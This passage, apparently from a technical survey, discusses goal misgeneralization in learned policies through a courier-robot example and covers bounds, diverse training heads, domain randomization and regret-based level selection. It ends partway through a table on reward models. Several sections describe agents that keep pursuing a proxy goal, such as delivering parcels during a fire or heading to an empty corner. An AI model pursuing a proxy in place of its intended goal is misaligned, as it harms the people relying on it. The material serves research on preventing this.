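In a real building, the lamp and siren may disagree in only a few per cent of recordings. The independence penalty would then push the heads to disagree on recordings where the two real rules agree. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address this with a method called ACE, for which the user supplies a minimum share of inputs on which the rules disagree. ACE trains the heads to disagree confidently only on the inputs where they are already most likely to differ.

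Across six datasets, a minimum of 10% gave the best results when the true share was 10%, but was less effective at higher shares. A minimum of 50% gave the best results when the true share was 50% or more, and poor results when it was lower. So the engineers still need a reasonable estimate of the true share, although Daniels and colleagues also propose a way to get one without labels. They describe goal misgeneralization as a similar problem, but their experiments, too, use classifiers.

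*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that most existing methods for adapting a model to unlabelled data did poorly on three benchmarks with spurious correlations, and some did worse than ordinary training. Many of these methods train the network to represent inputs from training and deployment similarly, which doesn't ensure that it uses the right feature. The paper's own method did much better.

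### Why more candidates may not help

Training more heads may not make up for these weaknesses, since Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two. With one choice of network on completely correlated Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether it trained two, three, four or five models, even though they always counted the best one.

They also give a theoretical reason why diversity alone doesn't guarantee that a good policy is among the candidates. Suppose there are two situations with the lamp on, and in each the robot can go or stop. The possible policies are go–go, go–stop, stop–go and stop–stop. If go–go is right, any two of the other three differ in at least half of the situations, but none is right in more than half. For n unlabelled inputs with two possible answers each, there can be 2n − 1 functions that differ this much from one another and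 are no better than guessing.

The methods work in practice because the network and its earlier training make some functions more likely to be learned than others. Relying on this bias seems more promising for tied inputs, where the labels at least make "follow the lamp" and "follow the siren" natural candidates, than for a lamp that never comes on.

The choice of network also has a large effect. On two benchmarks, the second-best network scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than the best. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, a simple feedforward network scored 89.2% and a convolutional network scored 56.7%. With the same training set but different unlabelled data, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%.

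If the engineers can list all the candidates, they can tell when to stop testing. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose choosing a test on which the remaining candidates disagree, discarding those that the result contradicts, and repeating until no allowed test separates the rest. If the original list included the correct candidate, every remaining candidate gives the right answer in every allowed test.

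They used this to work out which features image networks respond to, and needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. But the guarantee depends on the original list of candidate explanations. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, some certificates were wrong and nothing indicated the error. Twenty additional random tests exposed 69% of these wrong certificates.

### Attribute values with no training examples

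Most benchmarks with spurious correlations include every value of each feature and leave out only some combinations. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also studies attribute generalization, a setting closer to the constant lamp. In training, P(a | y, x) = 0 for some values of a that occur in the test, where y is the right answer, x is the features that determine it and a is some other attribute.

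"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. Three of the datasets mainly involve attribute generalization. ImageNetBG changes the backgrounds of photographs, NICO++ leaves some combinations of object and setting out of training, and Living17 tests animal classes on unfamiliar subtypes.

Several methods helped a lot when the training data contained some counterexamples to a spurious correlation. On the original Waterbirds, for example, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. The methods made no such progress on attribute generalization. Without attribute labels, ordinary training averaged 46.5% worst-group accuracy over the three datasets, and only 4 of the 16 alternatives did better. The best reached 48.0%, a small gain compared with the variation between runs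 on NICO++, where ordinary training scored 35.0 ± 4.1%.

These results are from 2023, and newer networks would probably score higher. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy, possibly because a larger collection contains more of the values missing from the later training set.

More data of the same kind would not have this effect. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the spurious feature behaves the same way in every training environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right features.

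### Predicting the failure without labels

Another approach is to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone. Some methods use the model's confidence, and others use how often several trained models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one, and −1 if it reverses the order.

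Agreement between models worked almost perfectly on small photographs with artificial noise and blur, where the correlation was 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.47 on the worst groups of Waterbirds, 0.16 on the worst groups of CelebA, and −0.53 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert. The average correlations across all ten methods on these three datasets were 0.06, 0.04 and −0.25.

Some of this may come from the design of the test. Each of the three test sets contained only the worst group, so all its examples had the same correct label. A method that compares the mix of predicted labels with the mix in ordinary data would give a bad score to a model that labeled every example correctly. This may explain why one such method had a correlation of −0.96 on Waterbirds.

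Yu and colleagues, though, took five methods that don't need a variety of labels and tested them on single categories of a dataset without strong spurious correlations, where the average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. The same methods average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert, so spurious correlation is probably an important cause of the failure. For example, networks trained on CelebA tend to be very confident that blond men are not blond.

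Accuracy on the training distribution is also an unreliable predictor of accuracy on unfamiliar data. On many benchmarks the two rise together across models, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that this pattern often results from pooling very different examples and does not hold within coherent subsets of the same benchmarks.

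The engineers therefore need some labelled cases with the value missing from training, and more than a few if they also use these cases to tune the training method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods on small datasets with very strong correlations. The validation sets contained so few examples of the rare groups that choosing models and settings became unreliable. With only four lamp-on cases, for example, one more mistake lowers a policy's measured accuracy on those cases by 25 percentage points.

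## Bounding reward and behaviour at unseen input values

Engineers with no records of the lamp being on can still bound how well the robot will do in the building. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the average reward in lamp-on episodes, and those episodes are only part of the total. This approach, called partial identification, derives the range of answers that the data and stated assumptions allow.

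Such a range would stay wide even with unlimited data of the same kind, so it is not a margin of error. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey covering many sciences, calls a range the correct form of the answer when support is missing and warns against reading it as a sign that the method is too weak.

### Bounds from the range of the reward

Khan and colleagues estimate the identified part of a policy's value from the data and bound the rest. They study policies that take actions the logging policy never took, but the same approach works for the lamp if the engineers know how often it is on when the policy is in use.

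Suppose that the robot's total reward per episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averages 0.9 with the lamp off, and that the lamp is on in 10% of the building's episodes. Then

J_use = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × J_on = 0.81 + 0.1 × J_on.

J_on is at least 0 and at most 1, so J_use lies between 0.81 and 0.91. Such limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who published them for treatment effects in 1990. Their width is the share of unsupported episodes times the range of the reward. Without further assumptions, no method can give a narrower range that is always right. The training data would be the same whether the robot earned nothing or the maximum whenever the lamp was on.

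If the alarm records show only that the lamp is on in 5% to 15% of episodes, the range widens to 0.765–0.915.

The range for the average can be narrow even if the robot fails in every fire. If the lamp is on in one episode in 1,000, J_use lies between 0.8991 and 0.9001 whatever the robot does in those episodes. The range is also narrow because the reward scale scores blocking a fire exit no lower than failing to deliver a parcel. If blocking an exit counted as −100, the lower limit would be about 0.80 with the lamp on in one episode in 1,000, and −9.19 with it on in 10% of episodes. The engineers should therefore report the range for J_on as well as the range for the average.

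Comparing two policies usually doubles the uncertainty, because the reward of each is unknown where support is missing. Deliver and Evacuate earn the same reward with the lamp off, so the difference between them is 0.1 times the difference in J_on and could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) does the same for treatment effects. It combines an estimate for people with adequate overlap and the worst case for everyone else. The result is informative if the second group is small relative to the effect in the first. In the text-message trial, for example, offering men a self-sampling kit raised the share who took a test by 32 percentage points. If this also holds for the men at a clinic where 57% of patients are women, the average effect at the clinic is between −43 and +71 points. At a clinic with 10% women, it would be between +19 and +39 points,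 so offering the kit would be better on average whatever its effect on women.

The unknown parts of two policies' values sometimes cancel when the policies are compared. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), which compares policies for choosing tools, gives a condition under which the data identify the difference in value between two policies but not the value of either. Suppose the engineers improve the robot's route planning so that it earns 0.94 with the lamp off, and leave its actions with the lamp on unchanged. The old version's value is between 0.81 and 0.91, and the new version's is between 0.846 and 0.946. These ranges overlap, but the new version is better by exactly 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036.

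### Bounds from smoothness

Khan and colleagues narrow the range with a Lipschitz assumption, which says that the average reward μ changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs:

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L × dist(x, x′).

If the data cover x′ but not x, then μ(x) lies within L × dist(x, x′) of μ(x′). Every supported input gives an interval like this, and the true value lies in all of them, so the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits apply. For a policy that takes the action in question with probability π(x), the lower limit on the unsupported part of its value is

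(1/n) Σᵢ π(xᵢ) × max{r_min, maxⱼ [μ̂(xⱼ) − L × dist(xᵢ, xⱼ)]}.

Here i indexes the unsupported inputs in a sample of n, j indexes the supported ones, r_min is the lowest possible reward, and μ̂ is a model of the average reward fitted to the supported data. The upper limit has the same form, with the signs reversed and the highest possible reward in place of r_min.

The formula leaves out the Lipschitz limits between pairs of unsupported inputs, which their values must also respect. Imposing all the constraints with a general-purpose solver could take on the order of n⁵ steps. Khan and colleagues prove that the constraints between unsupported inputs never change the answer. A path from a supported input to an unsupported one through another unsupported input is never shorter than the direct path, so the direct limit is always at least as tight. The formula therefore gives the exact answer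 in about n² steps. They also prove that with enough data it converges to the narrowest range that the assumption allows.

For the lamp, L times the distance is the most that turning it on can change the average reward. If that is 0.2, J_on is at least 0.7. It could be as high as the maximum of 1, because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1. J_use is then between 0.88 and 0.91.

| Largest change assumed | J_on | J_use |
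|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| 0.9 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.81 to 0.91 |

### How large a change to allow

The data can show that a chosen L is too small, but not that it is large enough. Khan and colleagues use the steepest slope between supported inputs as a minimum for L, and point out that the outcome may be much less smooth elsewhere. Suppose training temperatures ranged from 18 to 22 °C and the average reward fell by 0.02 per degree. L is then at least 0.02 per degree, but the reward could fall much more steeply at higher temperatures, for example if the motors overheat at 60 °C.

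For the lamp, the data don't give even a minimum, because measuring a slope requires episodes with both lamp states, so the figure of 0.2 is entirely an assumption. Khan and colleagues warn that for categories the assumption may hold only with a large L, because average outcomes can differ greatly between categories. If the robot earns nothing in a fire, the change is 0.9.

They recommend that the engineers decide what the policy has to achieve, work out how strong an assumption would guarantee it, and judge whether that assumption is plausible, rather than settle on one value of L in advance. If the robot must average at least 0.85, the engineers have to assume that the lamp changes the average reward by at most 0.5. That assumption might be easy to defend for a weekly alarm test but hard for a fire.

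The smoothness assumption can also determine what the robot should do. Suppose that in some corridor, with the lamp off, going forward earns an average reward of 0.9 and stopping earns 0.3. If turning the lamp on changes each average by at most 0.2, then going forward still earns at least 0.7 and stopping earns at most 0.5. Under this assumption, the robot should therefore go forward in that corridor whether the lamp is on or off.

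*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) makes this kind of reliance easier to see. Its method uses the Lipschitz assumption only where overlap is poor, and for each case there it lists the supported cases it extrapolates from. For a fire, that list would contain only lamp-off episodes.

### Tests on yeast data and news articles

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on real datasets with simulated policies, so they could compare the results with the true values. In the first test, the policy assigned yeast samples to one of four classes using eight measurements, and earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The logging policy was the same except that it never chose a class if the evaluated policy gave that class a probability below 5%.

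With samples of 10,000, the range contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% of trials for L = 3 and 98% for L = 5, compared with 99% for the Manski bounds. For L = 2, it did so in only 10% of trials, mostly because the fitted model changed faster than the assumption allowed, which left no range to report. An analyst would therefore have seen from the data that this L was too small. With samples of 1,000, the Manski bounds contained the true value in only 75% of trials. They are correct for unlimited data, but the identified part still has to be estimated, and the ranges don't allow for sampling error.

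The second test used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page from one hour in May 2009, when the site chose the featured article at random. Khan and colleagues kept 10,086 of these visits, which looked as though they came from a more cautious policy that showed only promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that showed random articles to some of these users as well, which left between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data without overlap.

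With L = 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. A model that simply extrapolated overestimated the click rate, but the ranges for larger values of L consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the original random data. Some of the narrowing was easy to achieve, because users click on only a few per cent of articles and the Manski bounds allow a click rate of 100% wherever overlap fails.

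Both tests also suited the method better than the lamp does. Their inputs were continuous, and the news policies differed only for users in the middle of a scale, next to users with complete data. These results give no basis for choosing a sensible L for an on/off input.

### Moving an input out of its usual range

Some questions about unseen values concern a shift in every episode's value rather than a single new value. If training temperatures ranged from 18 to 22 °C, the engineers might ask how well the robot would do if every episode were 3 °C warmer. An episode at 18 °C would move to 21 °C, which the data cover, but one at 22 °C would move to 25 °C, outside the training range. In causal inference, a rule that changes each case's existing value like this is called a modified treatment policy.

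*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) extends the Lipschitz bounds to such rules. It defines a region where the data are adequate, estimates the average outcome for the cases that stay inside it, and bounds the outcome for the cases that leave. The simplest version compares each outside case with the nearest point of the region. This gives the narrowest possible range when there is one continuous input, but with several inputs a more distant point may give a tighter limit if its average outcome is high enough to offset the distance.

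They apply the method to pesticides and high blood pressure in 259 women from California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to five of the seven kinds of pesticide were strongly correlated (0.70 to 0.88). Reducing all seven exposures by up to 20% left at least 97% of cases inside the region. Reducing exposure to neonicotinoids alone by 5% moved a quarter of cases outside it, and reducing it by 20% moved nearly half. This is a continuous version of the lamp and siren problem, where each input varies but many combinations are missing.

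For the cut in neonicotinoids alone, an ordinary analysis found a lower risk of high blood pressure for every reduction of 8% or more. Koo and colleagues allowed the risk to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance. Their interval excluded zero only for reductions of 4% to 7% and of 11%, so every reduction of 12% or more was compatible with no effect. In the ordinary analysis, confidence was highest for the largest reductions, where the estimates depended most on extrapolation.

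In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals from the ordinary method contained the true effect between 59% and 97% of the time, depending on how many cases left the region. Intervals from their method contained it at least 95% of the time. A third method dropped the poorly supported cases. Its intervals contained the effect for the whole population 37% of the time on average with samples of 500, but only 5% of the time with samples of 5,000, because more data made its estimates more precise for a different population.

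The method has two limits that matter for constant inputs. It compares cases only within the same category of each discrete input, so it gives no bound for a lamp state that never occurred. Its confidence intervals also require a region with some extent in every continuous direction, so they would not be available if the thermometer read exactly 20 °C throughout training. The bounds would still hold for a given L.

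### Choosing a policy by its worst case

Bounds can also guide the choice of a policy. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, look for the policy with the highest guaranteed value,

π_safe = argmax over π of min over m of V(π, m),

where m runs over all the models of the outcome that fit the data and the stated assumptions. In practice, if nobody has tried an action in some context, they use the lower limit on its reward.

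The method starts from an existing rule that always makes the same decision in the same situation. The data come from following this rule, so its value is known and its worst case equals its actual value. If the assumptions hold and the existing rule is among the candidates, the chosen policy can't be worse on average than the existing rule.

In their worked example, an input takes whole-number levels from 0 upwards, and the existing rule takes action 1 at level 10 and above. Action 1 is slightly better at every level. With a Lipschitz assumption, the safe policy extends action 1 down to level 4. Below that, the lower limit on the result of action 1 is no longer above the known result of action 0, so the policy keeps action 0. This gains 2.5% over the existing rule, compared with 4.2% for the best possible policy. They prove that the loss from this caution is never more than the remaining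 uncertainty about the outcomes.

The method's real-world application was a formula that scores arrested people in Dane County, Wisconsin, to help judges decide whether to release them. The formula is fixed, so none of the 1,891 cases could have received a different score. When the weight given to avoiding a new violent crime was low enough, the method could safely classify more people as lower risk. When the weight was high, it returned the existing scoring rule. It also kept the existing rule for recommending cash bail, because the data were too noisy to support a change.

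Other assumptions can replace smoothness. Suppose the robot has encountered the lamp and the siren separately and together, but has evacuated only when both were on. Delivering earned an average reward of 0.9 with both off, 0.6 with only the lamp on and 0.5 with only the siren on. If the effects of the two alarms add up, delivering with both on would earn 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.2. If evacuating with both on earned 0.7, the safe policy continues to evacuate in that case. With only one alarm on, the data contain no evacuations, and additivity alone puts no lower limit on the reward for evacuating, so the safe policy continues to deliver.

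The approach fails for a lamp that was never on, because no policy's value is known when the lamp is on. If the engineers assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, all four actions have a worst case of 0, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between them. The engineers would need information from outside the data to choose a fallback action.

### What an observer can predict from past behaviour

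A customer or regulator who has the robot's delivery records but no access to the robot itself might want to know which actions they can rule out for the day the lamp comes on.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) answers this question under three assumptions. The agent acts as if it had a world model, which is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of other variables and unobserved factors. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The agent is grounded, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer also knows these effects and sees the utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

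Suppose somebody sets a variable to the value z. For each decision d in context c, Theorem 1 limits the utility that the agent could expect. Among the training episodes in which the agent took decision d, let k be the share with both the context c and the value z, y the average utility in those episodes, and u the share without the value z. Then

low(d) = k × y / (k + u)

high(d) = (k × y + u) / (k + u).

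All three numbers can vary between decisions. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d has low(d) > high(d*). If no pair satisfies this, then for any two decisions there are world models that fit all the observations but rank the two differently.

Without a context, both denominators equal 1. The lower limit is then the total utility earned in episodes where z occurred, divided by the number of all episodes. The upper limit adds the fraction of episodes where z did not occur. These are again the Manski bounds, now for the agent's expected utility.

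Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is coded 0 or 1, an outcome of 1 is good, and there are five equally common types of patient.

| Type | Blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

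The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. In training, 40% of patients had this value. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, so its lower limit is 0.4 and its upper limit is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, so its limits are 0.2 and 0.8.

The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Neither lower bound is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the table. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the figures are 40% and 80%.

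Ruling out a decision takes a lot of data about the new value. Suppose z has probability q in training whatever the agent decides, and two decisions have success rates s and s* when it occurs. With no context, the condition becomes

q × (1 + s − s*) > 1.

In the medical example, q would have to be more than two thirds. Even if one decision always worked and the other never did, q would have to be more than one half.

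As q approaches zero, every lower limit approaches 0 and every upper limit approaches 1, so the theorem's expression tends to −1 for every pair of decisions. The same happens in any context, because k can't exceed q. If the lamp was never on, the observer can't rule out any of the robot's four actions, however many deliveries the records contain. One robot's world model could imply that it should hurry when the lamp is lit and another's that it should stop, and both robots would have predicted every training episode correctly.

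### Which extra assumptions help the observer

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions one at a time. The table gives the lower limits on each treatment's advantage in the medical example. A limit of −1 means the observer has learned nothing.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's model may be slightly wrong about training | −0.55 | −0.88 |
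| The AI pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of cases where the true outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure is 1 in 90% of new patients, for an unknown reason | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure has changed in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

If the agent detects only differences larger than a threshold λ, the observer can rule out a decision only when the theorem's expression is greater than λ, not just greater than 0.

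Training in several environments narrows the limits, and so does knowledge of the causal structure, such as evidence that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. But the structural result uses outcomes recorded at the variable's new value, and no outcomes were recorded with the lamp on. Extra environments help with the lamp only if it is on in at least one of them, and then it is no longer a constant input.

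The result concerns predictions from behaviour alone, and an observer who also knows how the engineers trained the robot may do better. In the small model described earlier, with "off" coded as 0 and weight decay on the lamp's weight, enough training removes the lamp's influence, so anyone who knew those settings could predict that the robot would ignore the lamp. The assumption of a world model may also fail. In the same model without weight decay, the robot responds to the lamp because of a random starting weight, not because it has learned to expect anything from a lit lamp.

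### What running the policy adds

The engineers don't need the theorem, because they can run the policy with the lamp on, as in the earlier tests. This shows them how the robot behaves for the observations they try, but not how much reward it would earn.

Suppose the test shows that the robot stops whenever the lamp is on. The training log still contains no rewards for stopping with the lamp on, so J_on could still be anything from 0 to 1. But someone who knows the building now has to judge only one action instead of four.

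Suppose that 60% of lamp-on episodes are alarm tests, and the building manager can say that a robot that stops during a test will finish late and earn 0.5. The other 40% are real alarms, and nobody is willing to estimate the reward for stopping in the corridor during one. J_on is then between 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and J_use is between 0.84 and 0.88. The upper limit is now below the 0.9 the robot earned in training, so the engineers know that its average reward in the building will be lower, even if stopping is the best response to every real alarm.

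## Making the input vary, and how much variation is enough

The bounds on J_on are wide because the training log contains no episodes with the lamp on. The engineers can add some. If they change the simulator so that the lamp comes on with probability α in every context, overlap holds and the training objective becomes

J_train(π) = (1 − α) × J_off(π) + α × J_on(π).

The robot's behavior with the lamp on now affects its training reward. This kind of training, on randomly varied versions of a simulator, is called domain randomization.

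What the robot learns from the new episodes depends on the reward it gets in them. The simulator's reward function counts only parcels, so if the engineers only make the lamp come on at random, the robot learns to ignore it. To prepare the robot for a fire, they also have to simulate smoke and exits, and reward it for getting out of the way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues) assumes a reliable reward in the added situations, but warns that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

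### Why a small share may change nothing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also work out when a small number of such episodes is not enough. They call each configuration of an environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than an amount C of the true reward. If the robot's proxy goal is "deliver parcels whatever happens", a level with a fire is distinguishing.

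Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it ends with one whose expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If a share α of training levels is distinguishing and α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the best pursues the proxy everywhere. It earns as much as the best policy in the non-distinguishing levels, and the distinguishing levels can lower its average reward by at most α.

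If a share β of the levels in use is distinguishing, this policy loses more than βC in use. The theorem shows only that the objective allows such a policy, not that training will find one.

The same arithmetic shows how much variation is enough. A policy can't beat the best one in lamp-off episodes, so if its total loss is at most ε, its average loss in lamp-on episodes is at most ε/α. The table uses ε = 0.01.

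| Share of lamp-on episodes | Largest possible average loss with the lamp on |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 2% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

This limit applies to the average over the lamp-on episodes that the simulator produces. If one lamp-on episode in fifty has a fire in the stairwell, the robot could fail in all of those and still stay within the 0.02 limit.

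### Selecting levels by regret

Instead of raising α by hand, engineers can use a training method that looks for levels where the policy does badly. The usual measure is regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same level. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible:

min over π of max over levels θ of Regret(π, θ).

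In practice, one part of the program, the adversary, picks levels where it estimates that regret is high, and the policy trains on those.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε in any mix of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original training distribution. Their proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level at once and the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mix of them. They also prove the converse, that only these policies stay within ε of the best for every mix.

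The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't tell some levels apart. Suppose the same lamp comes on for fires and drills, and the robot can't at first tell which it is. Evacuating earns 1 in a fire and 0 in a drill, and delivering earns the reverse. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by evacuating half the time, which gives a regret of 0.5 in both cases. But a policy that also has a regret of 0.5 in every other situation is still minimax-optimal, so the objective doesn't reward improving there. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) calls this problem regret stagnation.

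An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest reward can end up with mostly unsolvable ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried this, in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. For most training distributions, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. No policy can earn reward in such a level, so the agents learned very little and did badly even in ordinary mazes. An adversary that picks levels with high regret avoids this problem, because regret is zero in a level that no policy can solve.

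### Results in three mazes

The main experiments used three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels needed to keep a policy trained with domain randomization from learning the wrong goal.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
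| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The researchers trained agents with shares from 0.00001 to 0.1, and 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested them on distinguishing levels. The agents that did badly were still competent in ordinary levels and did well at the proxy goal, for example by going to the empty corner.

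The absolute number of distinguishing levels is a poor guide to whether there are enough. Under the paper's settings, a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.56 million levels, so 1% is more than 15,000 distinguishing levels. With the cheese in the corner, that was still too few for domain randomization. In CoinRun, about 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin made a large difference, but they were 2% of the total.

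The paper compares domain randomization with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the policy only on them. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based versions learned the right goal when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. They usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. The most robust combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, calculated from the best possible reward for each maze. It learned the right goal in all three environments at every share above zero, even at one level in 100,000. At that rate, a run of 200 million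 steps would generate only about 16 distinguishing levels, but ACCEL can fill its store with edited copies of them.

The regret-based methods took almost twice as long to run, because they also have to try out levels that they don't train on. Spending the extra time on domain randomization would have helped less. With the cheese on a dish and a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it did not perform as well after 1.5 billion steps as most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

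The 1% and 10% thresholds depend on the setup. In the dish experiment, the agent received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it received each once, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares, and adding more copies of the dish's position made domain randomization fail more often. An input that is easy for the network to use therefore seems to need more counterexamples.

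The range of new values also matters. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in the last 20% of every level, and the agents then found coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese near the corner in the distinguishing levels. Domain randomization did badly however large they made this region, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded. The games differ, but one plausible reason for the different results is that the coin's position varied in every training level, while the cheese moved in only a small share of them. A narrow range may be enough if the input varies in every training level.

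### When the regret estimate is wrong

Regret-based training can't help with a constant input unless something in the program can change that input. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, ACCEL learned the right goal only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese to a random place. For the courier robot, somebody would have to write code that starts a fire, and they could then use the same code for ordinary randomization.

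Regret can rarely be computed exactly outside small mazes, because that requires knowing the reward of the best possible policy. A common substitute is the highest reward the agent has earned in the level, minus its current average. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent was unlikely to earn a high reward there by chance. The estimated regret therefore stayed low, and the adversary chose other levels. In the same way, if the robot has never evacuated during a fire, its best result in a fire is poor, so its estimated regret is low even though it could do better.

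Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, criticize this estimate for the same reason. In their example, a few randomly generated mazes have a locked door between the agent and the goal, so the agent has to fetch a key first. These are the mazes that the agent most needs to practise, but it may never solve one by luck. Their alternative uses the agent's own predictions of future reward, V(s). Leaving out discounting, regret is at least

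max over t of [reward earned up to time t + V(sₜ)] − V(s₀),

if V is correct and the environment is deterministic. From any state along its path, the current policy can expect to earn V from then on, so the best policy can do at least as well as the best of these totals. Their full measure averages a version of this over the whole episode, and it outperformed existing estimates in their experiments.

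A learned V may be too high, which would make unsolvable levels look promising, so Mead and colleagues score any level the agent has never solved as zero. This rule could be a problem for goal misgeneralization. A robot that keeps delivering parcels during every fire has never "solved" a level with a fire, so the method would discard all such levels.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the usual estimates of regret followed the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Their method instead selects levels by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it never succeeds, so a robot that never evacuates would again get no practice with fires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues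 note that nobody had studied this approach for goal misgeneralization.

All of these substitutes work better if the agent sometimes does the right thing by accident. If it never does, the engineers may be able to calculate the best possible reward for the situations they care about. For the robot in a fire, they might only need to find the shortest route to an exit. They can also set the share of fires directly instead of relying on the adversary to find them.

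### Correlated features in reward models

The mazes vary one feature at a time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied reward models whose training data contains features that vary together. They used responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the correct reward as ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following. The reward models received only the texts and a label for which response was better, and had to learn the reward from these.

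A pair of responses says little about the two weights if one response is better in both respects, since any positive weights would then give the same answer. The useful pairs are those in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the score differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π.

This share has the same role as α in the mazes. The researchers trained models on sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations and tested them both on similar pairs and on conflicting pairs only.

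| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
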